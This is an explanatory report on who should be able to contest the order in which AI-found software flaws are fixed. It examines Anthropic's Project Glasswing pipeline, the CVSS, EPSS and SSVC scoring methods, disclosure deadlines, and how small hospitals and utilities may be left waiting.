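# Who should be able to contest the priorities that AI systems set, such as which software flaws are fixed first

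## The decisions at issue and what it means to contest them

A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software that an attacker could use to break in, steal data or stop a system working. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only users who have installed it. Hendrix and Faler (2026) write in *Bugmageddon?* that AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them since April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview. Somebody therefore has to choose which flaws to fix first, and that choice leaves some people exposed for longer than others. Most of those people have no say in it. Who should be able to challenge the order, and who should have to respond, is an open question.

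Suppose a small rural hospital keeps its patient records in an open-source program, one whose code anyone may read and reuse. An AI system scans several hundred such programs and ranks 3,000 possible flaws, of which reviewers can check 500 this month. The flaw in the hospital's program is ranked number 2,100. Nobody has told the hospital about the flaw or its rank.

The case is invented, but it is close to real ones. According to SecurityWeek's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software*, an autonomous analyser built by the security firm Aisle found 39 problems in OpenEMR, a records program that more than 100,000 healthcare providers use for over 200 million patients. The backlog is also real. By 2 November 2026, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws that Anthropic's models had produced. Small hospitals are poorly placed to protect themselves. According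 to Health-ISAC's *Rural Hospitals Turn to Threat Intelligence Networks to Strengthen Cybersecurity Defenses*, the United States has more than 2,000 rural hospitals, many of them short of money and staff, while security experts tend to concentrate on bigger targets. Slow patching can disrupt care. In a public comment, FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, said that attackers used a known but unpatched flaw against Lehigh Valley Health Network in February 2023 and caused significant delays.

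Security engineers have settled names for the parties. The finder is the person, company or AI system that discovers a flaw. The maintainer is the person or group responsible for the software, often unpaid when the software is open source. The hospital is an operator, which means it runs software that others wrote. CERT/CC, which has coordinated the handling of flaws since 1988, calls the maintainer the "vendor" and the operator the "deployer" in its *Terms and Definitions*, a standard reference. Triage means checking reported flaws, judging how serious they are and deciding the order in which to handle them. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer about a flaw privately and publishes the details only after a patch or a deadline. This is because, as CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* explains, knowledge of a flaw helps attackers if operators have no way to protect themselves.

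The patient whose records the program stores is an affected party, someone whose risks the decision changes whether or not she took part in it. None of the names above fits her.

### The size of the queue in 2026

The main public catalogue of software flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each flaw a number. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. The rise within the year matters more than the difference between the two trackers. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset built from the catalogue's own records, shows 4,275 new entries in January, 7,815 in June and 17,223 in November. Nearly 8,000 of the November entries were rated "critical" or "high" severity,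 so even a list limited to the serious flaws would be very long.

Cornelißen quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, who attributes most of the flood to AI-assisted searching. Little of it comes from any single company. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 entries, about 0.5% of the year's total, and the rest come from many researchers and firms using their own AI tools.

According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit a steady 1.4% or so of published flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October release carried 1,415 advisories, compared with about 100 a month before June, and that attackers had exploited one of the 1,415. Most flaws could wait for months without doing harm, but 1.4% of 100,000 is still 1,400 flaws, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will be. A low-ranked flaw that is harmless by itself may also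 be dangerous in combination with another. In *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), the security executive Rocky Giglio warns that attackers can now use AI to chain together the lesser bugs that remain after a firm has fixed only the top-scoring ones.

Hinton reports that researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit, expect the surge in newly found flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code. That would eventually shorten the queue for fixes, but it would not help anyone waiting in it now.

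### Five decisions under one word

"Priority" sounds like a single choice. It covers at least five, and different people make them.

AI companies have so far mostly decided who gets to use their AI tools before any flaws are found. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted partners through Project Glasswing so that they could harden their software. Quartz (2026) reported that members at first could not share their findings outside the programme. OpenAI opened a similar scheme on 7 May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The companies' control over access is weakening, because anyone can download and run open-weight models, which Alspach counts among the year's advances in finding flaws.

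Whoever holds the tool then picks whose code to scan, and this too is usually a company's decision. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, and closed-source software where Anthropic has authorisation. A firm that sells closed hospital software can therefore refuse a scan, and its customers may never learn that it did. Among open-source programs, Anthropic scans "widely used" ones, according to its *About this dashboard*. That is sensible if the aim is to protect the most users per hour of work, but a program that only forty clinics depend on may never be scanned.

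An AI system's own output has the most influence during triage. Claude models rate the severity of findings, six outside security firms reproduce and re-rate those they receive, and Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity flaws when reporting. Because human checking is the slowest step, a model's first rating can affect whether anyone looks at a flaw in a given month, although Anthropic sets the policy that determines how the rating is used.

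The next decision is whom to tell about a flaw and when. The finder sets the timing. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details publicly after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high and after 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out if that is sooner. For flaws reported before that date, its deadline is 90 days. Maintainers can ask for more time, and when they disagree with the company about how serious a flaw is, the company generally defers to them. Operators learn of the flaw later, often from the patch itself, which attackers can also read. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's researchers think it possible that attackers are using AI to compare old and new versions of a program to work out what the patch fixed. A hospital that is slow to install a patch may therefore be in more danger just after its release than just before.

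The last decision, which patch to write and install first, falls to the maintainer who writes the patch, often a volunteer, and the operator who installs it. Many companies take weeks or months to install a patch, according to Alspach. Money makes a large difference. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos found, Hendrix and Faler note, but a rural hospital with a lean IT staff could not do the same. Outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere suggested that rushed patching was breaking things. Governments mostly advise private operators at this stage. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for instance, keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have already used.

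The hospital controls only part of the final step. It can choose how quickly to install a patch, but someone has to write the patch first.

### Standing, and what falls short of it

Suppose the hospital does hear, through a researcher, that its records program has a flaw and that the flaw is far down the list. It writes to the finder and asks for the flaw to be moved up. At present, the letter is only a complaint, and the finder owes the hospital nothing in response.

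Standing would change that, because it is a recognised entitlement to bring a challenge that the decision-maker or a reviewer must answer. Courts have their own, narrower tests for standing. The hospital might still receive a reasoned refusal, but it would be better off because it could show that the reasons rested on a mistake, such as a belief that no hospital exposes the program to the internet.

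Contesting a decision is different from taking part beforehand. A company might invite hospitals to comment on its severity criteria before it adopts them, and the criteria might improve as a result. But commenting on the criteria doesn't give a hospital a way to challenge a particular ranking that later goes wrong. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations on automated decisions by government, calls for both public notice and consultation while an agency is planning a system, and notice to each person afterwards so that he or she can contest the result.

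Outside oversight is also different from contesting a decision. An auditor or regulator who inspects a finder's rankings may well discover that hospitals fare badly. A hospital benefits from that inspection, but it cannot start or direct one, or require anyone to answer its specific objection.

People also confuse openness with the power to challenge decisions. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) argues that disclosure is meaningful only when it connects to people's lives and gives them a way to act. In Anthropic's public ledger of findings, for example, an entry consists of a date and a cryptographic fingerprint until the company has notified the maintainer. The fingerprint is a string of characters that outsiders can later use to check the published details. It guards against rewriting the record, but the hospital cannot tell from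 it that an entry concerns its own software.

Under the present arrangements, maintainers come closest to having standing to contest priorities, because Anthropic generally accepts their view of a flaw's severity. But this depends on Anthropic's policy, which the company can change.

### Challenging a place in the queue or the rule behind it

The hospital could object in two ways. It could argue that the finder misjudged this flaw, because the finder's rating is based on the assumption that an attacker needs a password, and the version hospitals run doesn't require one. Or it could accept that the finder applied its criteria correctly but object to the criteria themselves. If the priority rule, the general criterion a finder uses to order cases, is based on the number of installations, then software that runs in few places will always come late, however many lives depend on it.

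An objection of the first kind needs technical evidence about one case and has to be handled quickly, because an attacker may be using the flaw by next week. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision. A hospital could often meet the lower standard by showing how it uses the program, and a reviewer with the necessary skill could then examine the code.

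An objection to the rule takes less technical knowledge than a challenge to a single ranking, but it raises harder questions of value, such as how many small clinics weigh as much as one large bank. It also affects more people. Checkers with time for 500 flaws cannot take on another without dropping one, so a successful challenge to a single ranking displaces one operator, who probably never hears of it, while a change of rule moves thousands at once. A dispute over the rule can wait for a few weeks of argument, but an urgent flaw cannot.

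The burden of proof shifts too. Huang and Grote observe that a person affected by a decision has to detect the error when disputing that one decision, whereas developers and the authorities that use a model have to show that it is reliable overall. By analogy, a finder should have to defend its priority rule even if no hospital has yet proved that the rule harmed it.

### Two definitions of contestability

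Writers on AI disagree about how much "contestability" should cover. Huang and Grote define it narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision about them be revoked. "Revoked" here includes milder remedies, such as a review or a rerun. A typical case is a job applicant rejected by an automated screening model. The applicant challenges a decision that has already been made, and the applicant and the employer are opponents.

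Kars Alfrink and colleagues define contestability much more broadly. Under their definition, which *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) adopts, contestable AI systems are "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle", and a set procedure connects the people subject to decisions with the people in control. People can intervene while developers are still building a system, before it has made any decisions.

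Huang and Grote have a fair reason for resisting the broad account. The information that justifies using a model on a whole population may be very different from what one rejected applicant needs, and a definition that doesn't distinguish the two is a poor guide to what a company should disclose. The broad account is also less developed. According to *Contestable Camera Cars*, nobody had yet validated the account's design framework, and practitioners lacked examples to work from.

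For rankings of flaws, however, the narrow definition fits badly. The decision is about code that the hospital and perhaps thousands of other operators run, so nobody corresponds to the rejected applicant. The hospital usually does not know there is a decision to contest, because coordinated disclosure depends on secrecy. Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that a machine makes the whole decision, while here a model, a security firm, a company and a volunteer may each have influenced the order. Above all, revoking the decision comes too late. An employer can reconsider an applicant, but nobody can take back the patient records that thieves copied before the flaw was fixed.

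Landau and colleagues define contestability as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision". This report extends the definition to rules as well as results, and uses the term for the degree to which people outside the body that made a decision can challenge and change it. Ordering a list of bugs is arguably outside the scope of Landau and colleagues' work, because they had decisions about individuals in mind and set aside back-office automation that affects nobody's rights. That objection is persuasive for a single minor bug in a single program, but much less so for a rule that keeps small hospitals at the back of the queue every month.

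There are five main views about who should set or contest the priorities of AI systems. Some would leave the order of fixes to AI companies and software maintainers, who know the code and do the work. Others want governments to set it, because an attack on a hospital or a water utility is a public danger. A third group would let those who bear the risk contest the order, whether or not they understand the code. A fourth would send challenges to an independent body with no stake in the outcome. A fifth would have citizens, usually in panels chosen by lot, set the priority rules and leave individual rankings to experts.

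## How a ranking of software flaws is made

A ranking of software flaws depends on several judgements, and anyone who contests it has to find the one that went wrong. Some are estimates of fact, such as how likely attackers are to use a flaw, while others are choices about whose losses matter most. Security teams commonly use three public scoring methods, which mix the two kinds of judgement in different proportions.

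### CVSS, EPSS and SSVC

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), now in version 4.0, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. An assessor records how an attacker would reach the software, how difficult the attack would be, what access rights the attacker would need and whether a user would first have to do something, such as open a file. The assessor also records how badly the attack would damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and anything above that "critical".

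Public databases carry the Base score, which is the same whoever runs the software. A flaw in a program would have the same Base score whether the program ran in a bakery or an operating theatre. Under *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification from FIRST, the US non-profit that owns the method, assessors assume the worst about current attacks and the operator's circumstances until someone supplies better information. An operator can supply this only if it has staff who know how. Version 4.0 gives suppliers a field for recording that a flaw could injure people, but according to FIRST's overview, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, that field has no effect on the final score. A risk of injury affects the score only if the operator enters it when calculating its own adjusted score.

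Trained assessors also disagree about the same flaw. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for ICS-CERT as of 07/07/2026* (2026) compares ratings by ICS-CERT, a US government team for industrial control systems, with those of NVD's analysts, and reports 79.4% agreement. In one case, ICS-CERT thought the attack was difficult and needed a user's help, while the NVD analysts thought it was easy and needed none.

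Severity is a poor guide to which flaws attackers try to exploit. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) calculated that if defenders had patched every published flaw with a severity score of 7 or more, they would have fixed 82.1% of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit in December 2022. But they would have had to patch about 110,000 flaws, or 58.1% of all published flaws. Hardly any organisation could patch that many. Earlier research cited in the paper found that the median company fixed about 15.5% of its open flaws in a month.

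The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. Version 3, which Jacobs and colleagues built, could have reached the same 82% coverage with fewer than 14,000 patches. It used 1,477 variables for each flaw, including the type of error, the maker of the software, the CVSS ratings, the number of mentions on Twitter and whether anyone had published working attack code. The model learned from records of attempted attacks that four security organisations had collected through sensors around the world.

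Version 5 of EPSS is now in use. Empirical Security, the company that trains the model, says in its announcement, *EPSS V5 Is Here*, that this version covers more than 318,000 flaws. On a scale where random guessing would score about 0.025 and perfect ranking would score 1, version 5 scored 0.633 on data from May 2026, compared with 0.514 for version 4.

These gains have made the scores harder for outsiders to check. The first version of EPSS used 16 variables and worked in a spreadsheet, so a hospital could have reproduced any score it doubted. By version 3, a central operator had to run the model, partly on data owned by private firms. Outsiders can read the scores for free but cannot recalculate them.

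The EPSS score takes no account of consequences. An attempt counts whether or not it succeeds, and a probe of a bakery's website counts as much as an attack on a dialysis unit. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* on EPSS advises users to set the estimate aside once they have real evidence of attacks. EPSS also covers only flaws with a published entry in the CVE catalogue, which is a more serious gap for flaws that AI finds. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 catalogue numbers that were in public use but had no entry. A flaw that an AI system found this morning has no EPSS score, so the finder can't use the best public forecast of attacks to decide which of its findings to check first.

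Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision where the other methods produce a number. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It is a decision tree, a fixed set of questions whose answers lead to an action. The agency's own tree, which CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes, has five questions:

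- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
- Could they automate the attack?
- How much control would they gain?
- How far do essential services depend on the software?
- How much would the public suffer?

The four possible outcomes range from "track", which means fixing the flaw in the normal cycle, to "act", which means fixing it as soon as possible.

The last two answers depend on who gives them. *SSVC.pm* (2026), a developer's blog post about a tool for looking up SSVC values, works through a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component. CISA supplied the three technical answers, each at its most serious level. The user answered "minimal" to the questions about essential services and the public, and the outcome was "attend", one level below the top. A hospital that relied on Log4j would have good reason to answer those two questions differently.

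In *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance*, CERT/CC accepts that two teams may reach different outcomes from the same facts, as long as each writes down its choices and applies them consistently. It suggests that a group of healthcare organisations could add its own question about patients' privacy.

Since SSVC's rules are public, outsiders can find mistakes in them. CERT/CC's *Human Impact* explains how to combine danger to people with disruption to an organisation's work. A flaw that could kill someone but would only slightly degrade the organisation's work has "high" impact under the written definition but "medium" impact in the table further down the page. The two conflict in four of the sixteen combinations, and the table always gives the lower level. A hospital could point to the exact row and ask for a correction, which it could not do with an EPSS score.

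The US government has removed the questions about essential services and public harm from the version that binds its own agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive issued on 10 June to federal civilian agencies, bases its deadlines for fixing flaws on four facts: whether CISA lists the flaw as already exploited, whether the machine is reachable from the internet, whether attackers could automate the attack, and whether they would gain partial or total control. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists the deadline for every combination. A flaw might give an attacker total control of a machine. If CISA doesn't list the flaw as exploited, the machine isn't reachable from the internet and the attack can't be automated, a federal agency may leave the flaw until the next major upgrade, even if the machine holds medical records.

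Verma and Hindman (2026), in *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE*, describe this as replacing a fuzzy question with a measurable one. They work for a security vendor that sells help with this measurement, but the description is fair, because an auditor can much more easily check whether a server faces the internet than whether the public would suffer. But the change leaves no question about who gets hurt. CISA says it publishes the technical answers for every flaw in the catalogue, but VulnCheck found them for only 45.8%.

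The choice of scoring method therefore largely determines the ranking. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared scoring systems on the flaws in Microsoft's monthly releases and found that they put different flaws at the top. The systems measure different things, so this doesn't show that any of them is faulty. But "we followed the standard score" doesn't fully explain to a hospital why it has to wait for a fix.

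### From candidate to patch at Anthropic

Most of the information these methods need doesn't exist yet when Anthropic's pipeline begins. Claude models search open-source code, add every distinct crash or suspected flaw to a list of candidates, and rate each one's severity as critical, high, medium or low. No outsider has seen the findings yet, so Claude's rating is the only one.

The six outside firms then test whether the candidates they receive are real flaws and rate them again. After that, Anthropic or the firm reports the flaw to the maintainer. Anthropic sends many findings directly to the maintainer, without review by the firms. The table gives Anthropic's figures for 2 November 2026.

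| Step | Findings | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude lists a candidate and rates it | 37,966 | Model |
| An outside firm reviews it | 6,376 | People at the firm |
| The firm confirms that it is real | 6,009 | People at the firm |
| The maintainer receives a report after a firm's review | 1,862 | People at the firm, then the maintainer |
| The maintainer receives a report without a firm's review | 3,225 | Model, then the maintainer |
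| The maintainer acknowledges the report | 3,635 | Maintainer |
| The maintainer releases a patch | 629 | Maintainer |

The outside firms had reviewed about one candidate in six. If none of the direct reports also went through a firm, more than 28,000 candidates had reached neither a firm nor a maintainer. Nobody knows how many of those are real. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but those may not be typical, so the same rate shouldn't be assumed for the rest. Even if only half of the rest were real, that would be about 14,000 flaws.

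Direct reports now make up 63% of the 5,087 that maintainers have received. When Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) appeared in May, the company had sent 1,129 reports without vetting them, and it explained that maintainers had asked for these direct reports. The November dashboard lists such requests as only one reason for reporting directly. A direct report reaches the maintainer sooner, which helps if the flaw is real. However, maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to weed out false alarms, which paid reviewers would otherwise do. Until the maintainer replies, the only severity rating is Claude's.

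A flaw can have up to three severity ratings. Anthropic records the rating Claude gave when it first analyzed the flaw, the outside firm's if a firm reviewed it, and the maintainer's if the maintainer provides one, typically in a public advisory. The maintainer's view usually prevails in a dispute, but it comes after the other ratings have influenced when the report went out.

The best public evidence on Claude's ratings is from May. By then, outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 were real, and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them, so nearly a third of the real flaws were overrated. That is a respectable record for a first sift. The mistakes wasted reviewers' time, but they left people exposed for longer only by taking up places in the queue.

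A hospital has more to fear from the opposite mistake, because if the model rates a dangerous flaw as low, people may not look at it for months. Of the 23,019 candidates that Anthropic had in May, the model had rated nearly 17,000 medium or low. Anthropic did not report in its May update how many of those deserved a higher rating. Reviewers could estimate the number with little work by checking a random sample of these candidates each month.

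Another group of flaws has passed human review but is still waiting to be reported to maintainers. Until a flaw is reported, the maintainer who could fix it may not know it exists. By November, firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports by that route. The real backlog is smaller than the difference of 4,147, because the confirmed total includes duplicates and flaws that other people had already reported. In May, Anthropic counted 827 waiting flaws, including only those rated high or critical. Anthropic blames limited capacity for the backlog.

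Anthropic contacts maintainers according to how serious the findings are and how many reports they already have. Considering their workload is reasonable, since several maintainers had said by May that they were badly overstretched, and some had asked the company to slow down. But a clinic's place in the queue then depends partly on how busy one volunteer is, so two equally severe flaws can wait for very different lengths of time for reasons unrelated to the people at risk.

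Only 12% of the reports have led to a patch. Few of these flaws will ever get an EPSS score under present practice, because EPSS scores only flaws that have CVE numbers. By Anthropic's count, its findings had received 230 CVE numbers by November, and most of its other advisories were in a separate system run by the code-hosting site GitHub. An operator that uses EPSS to choose which patches to install first would have no score for the flaws without CVE numbers.

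### The same facts in two orders

Even without these gaps in its information, a triage team would still have to decide how to use the facts. For example, a team might be ranking three invented flaws: A is in a cloud tool, B in clinic software and C in a controller for water pumps. The team first multiplies the probability of an attack by the number of organisations exposed and by the loss each would suffer, measured on a common scale. In a second version, it also multiplies by a weight that is higher when the victims are less able to protect themselves.

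| Flaw | Probability | Organisations | Loss each | Total | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cloud tool | 0.30 | 1,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.5 | 1,500 |
| B: clinic software | 0.05 | 200 | 200 | 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 |
| C: water controller | 0.02 | 500 | 250 | 2,500 | 1.5 | 3,750 |

Adding the weights reverses the order from A, C, B to B, C, A. The facts are the same in both versions, and only a value judgement has changed.

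Leaving out the weights is still a judgement, because it gives every victim a weight of 1. Putting losses on a common scale requires another judgement about how many lost days of a cloud service are as bad as a cancelled operation. Security experts have no special authority on that question.

A reasonable objection to the weights is that they count the same advantage twice. If the cloud tool's customers can protect themselves with backups and round-the-clock monitoring, their expected losses should already be lower. The objection is partly right, and a careful team would include such facts in the loss figures. A defender of the weights then has to argue on moral grounds that a loss matters more when it falls on people who had no means of preventing it. Some people will reject that argument, and more data about the flaws will not change their minds.

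A small factual correction can affect the ranking as much as a change of values. Without any weights, the clinic software comes first if its total is above 3,000, which requires a probability of attack above 0.075. If the true probability is 0.08 and the team used 0.05, an error of three percentage points puts the clinics last in the queue instead of first. The clinics could contest the team's figure if they had evidence that it was wrong.

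### Bias from uneven security data

In practice, a figure like 0.05 would come from a model that learned from past attacks, and some critics believe that such models underestimate the danger to places like clinics. Vakulov (2026) explains why in *When AI Algorithms Decide Who Gets Hacked Next*. Security models learn from logs and alerts. Large firms have monitoring tools that produce a lot of this data, while small clinics, charities and organisations in poorer countries produce very little. Most of the attacks the model finds are therefore at large firms, and a clinic that records nothing looks safe. The model then directs more attention to the large firms, where analysts investigate more closely and label more incidents, which become training data for the next version.

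Vakulov's argument is plausible, but he made it in the trade press and offers no measurements of his own. He also writes mainly about tools that monitor organisations' networks, and a ranking of flaws works differently.

Research on exploit prediction supports part of the claim. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that the sensors behind EPSS usually sit where an organisation's network meets the public internet. They are less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices and industrial control systems, which puts both the clinic and the water utility in the example at a disadvantage. Most of the sensors also work by matching known patterns, so they miss an attack if nobody has written a pattern for it. Security firms probably write fewer patterns for obscure software than for Microsoft's. Version 3 of EPSS has no separate variables for makers with fewer than ten catalogued flaws, because adding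 them had not improved its accuracy.

The usual accuracy tests would not reveal this problem. Jacobs and colleagues found that EPSS probabilities closely matched the rate of attacks in the following month, but they counted only attacks recorded by the same sensors. If the sensors miss attacks on infusion pumps, the model will underestimate how likely such attacks are, and its estimates will still look accurate in the test.

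*Technical Report -- Expected Exploitability* (2021) looked for bias in 12 sources of evidence about which flaws had working exploits. It tested whether a flaw's appearance in each source was statistically independent of the type of flaw and the product affected. Every source failed the test for at least four characteristics, even after a strict correction for running many tests. The paper treats this as evidence of bias in the sources. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because attackers prefer some products to others and even a perfectly accurate source would fail the test. The result also concerns kinds of software, and provides little information about the size or wealth of the organisations that run it.

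There is evidence on the other side too. EPSS's data suppliers run hundreds of thousands of sensors in organisations of all sizes and industries, and Jacobs and colleagues think it plausible that the data represent mass exploitation as a whole. Some of the sensors are honeypots, decoy machines meant to attract attackers, which record attacks whether or not real victims keep logs. Most importantly, EPSS scores flaws, not organisations, so if a rural hospital and a bank run the same web server, the hospital benefits when the bank's sensors detect attacks on that server.

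Vakulov's claim is therefore too broad for rankings of flaws. Small organisations that use common software probably lose little by producing no data of their own. The danger is greater for specialised software that runs mainly in places with few sensors, and for attacks aimed at a handful of victims. The clinic's records program and the water controller fit that description much better than the cloud tool does.

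Anthropic's pipeline can neglect the same software for a different reason, because Anthropic prefers widely used software and can leave out a program that few clinics run. Better training data would not fix that, however well the models read code. Programs with no recorded incidents should still benefit, since the models read code directly and don't rely on past attacks. The published findings include one high-severity flaw in DHIS2, a platform that many countries' health ministries use, and another in open62541, a library for industrial systems.

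Vakulov proposes testing for the bias directly by running identical attacks against organisations that produce a lot of data and organisations that produce little, and comparing how the systems respond. Researchers could test rankings by taking the attacks that investigators confirmed after breaches at hospitals and water utilities, and checking what probability EPSS had given each flaw a month earlier. If those probabilities were consistently too low, hospitals and utilities would have grounds to contest every ranking that relied on them.

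## The view that AI companies and software maintainers should decide

One view is that the AI company that found a flaw and the software's maintainer should decide any dispute over its priority. If a hospital can show that a flaw in software it uses is ranked too low, only these two can do much about it. They know the code, can act within days, can keep the flaw secret and do the work of fixing it.

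Maintainers' knowledge of the code helps prevent effort from being wasted on mistaken reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, have received reports from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans open-source projects. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), they had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. The other nine were waiting for assessment. If a hospital had won a challenge that put one of those 19 first in the queue, the maintainers would have spent their time on a flaw that did not exist.

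Appeals could also delay urgent fixes. In May 2026, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. An appeal that held up the work for a week would extend that to three weeks.

Giving operators the right to contest priorities would also mean telling more people about unpatched flaws, since a hospital can't argue about a flaw it has never heard of. If 5,000 organisations run a program, any one of them could leak the details.

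Finally, an outsider who could change the order of repairs would often be directing unpaid volunteers. Repairs seem to go faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, users of one of its models patched more than 2,100 flaws. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The two groups of flaws are not strictly comparable, but Anthropic's explanation is plausible: businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source reports had to go through coordinated disclosure to volunteers. Letting outsiders appeal the order of repairs would add another step to that process.

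These are good arguments for letting maintainers settle technical questions and choose their own work. They are weaker arguments for letting AI companies decide, because those companies usually know a program less well than its maintainers do and don't have to look after it for years. Maintainers also may not know where their code runs, since anyone can download an open-source program without telling them. A hospital that uses the program may therefore know something about the danger that neither the maintainer nor whoever found the flaw does. Ranking flaws also involves value judgements, which knowing the code doesn't settle.

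### How Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the clearest example of a company making these choices. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 with partners that were mostly large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco. The other partners were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to Mythos Preview, and promised up to $100 million in credits for using it. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme.

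Anthropic kept the group small to give defenders a head start. The model had found thousands of severe flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and could also write code to exploit such flaws. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long. Some outsiders agreed with the restriction, including the independent developer Simon Willison, who wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

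At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz reported in May that Anthropic was changing the terms to let partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, maintainers and the public, provided they followed the norms of responsible disclosure. Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, had written to the company that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks.

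How much the pressure mattered is unclear, since Anthropic said it made the change because the programme had matured. The old rule had affected thousands of organisations outside the programme, none of which could formally challenge it. They relied on partners' goodwill and a congressman's interest. Some did benefit, and Quartz reported that large US banks were sharing findings with community and regional banks that had no access to Mythos.

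In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries that the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company selected members because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

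That rule sets priorities by size and, like Anthropic's preference for scanning widely used programs, puts software for a few rural clinics near the back of the queue. Anthropic consulted its partners, the security industry, maintainers and the US government about the expansion. It did not mention consulting patients' groups or small utilities, which would have had the most obvious reason to object to a size threshold.

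In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be the best place for such work. In October, it merged Glasswing with its other access scheme and moved the existing members to the highest of three tiers.

### Whom the disclosure policies let object

A company's disclosure policy determines who can object after it has found a flaw. Anthropic usually defers to maintainers on severity, tries to agree on a manageable pace with them before sending a project many reports, and may grant another 14 days to a maintainer who is making progress on a fix. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maintainer's view of its severity no longer affects the deadline, which is seven days with a possible extension of seven more.

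The table compares the current deadlines with those for flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Both sets come from Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

| What the deadline covers | Reported before 2027 | Reported from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a critical or high-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
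| Publishing a flaw that attackers already use | 7 days | 7 days |
| Going to an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't answer | 30 days | 15 days |
| Releasing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

Operators have no comparable way to object. Suppose Anthropic rates a flaw in a clinic's software as high and the maintainer rates it as medium. Anthropic will usually defer to the maintainer, so the target for publication moves from 30 days to 45. The clinic may have good evidence that the flaw is serious, but the policy doesn't describe a way to submit it. Anthropic brings in an outside coordinator when a maintainer doesn't respond, but not when an operator complains.

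Anthropic takes operators into account. It holds back technical details after a patch so that users have time to install it, and it may wait longer if installation is unusually complex or the software is very widely used. When the same flaw affects many projects at once, it aims to notify "affected parties" before the flaw becomes public. Operators could benefit from these measures but would have no way to request them. For example, a hospital whose infusion pumps take three months to update would have to rely on Anthropic or the pumps' maker to consider that delay.

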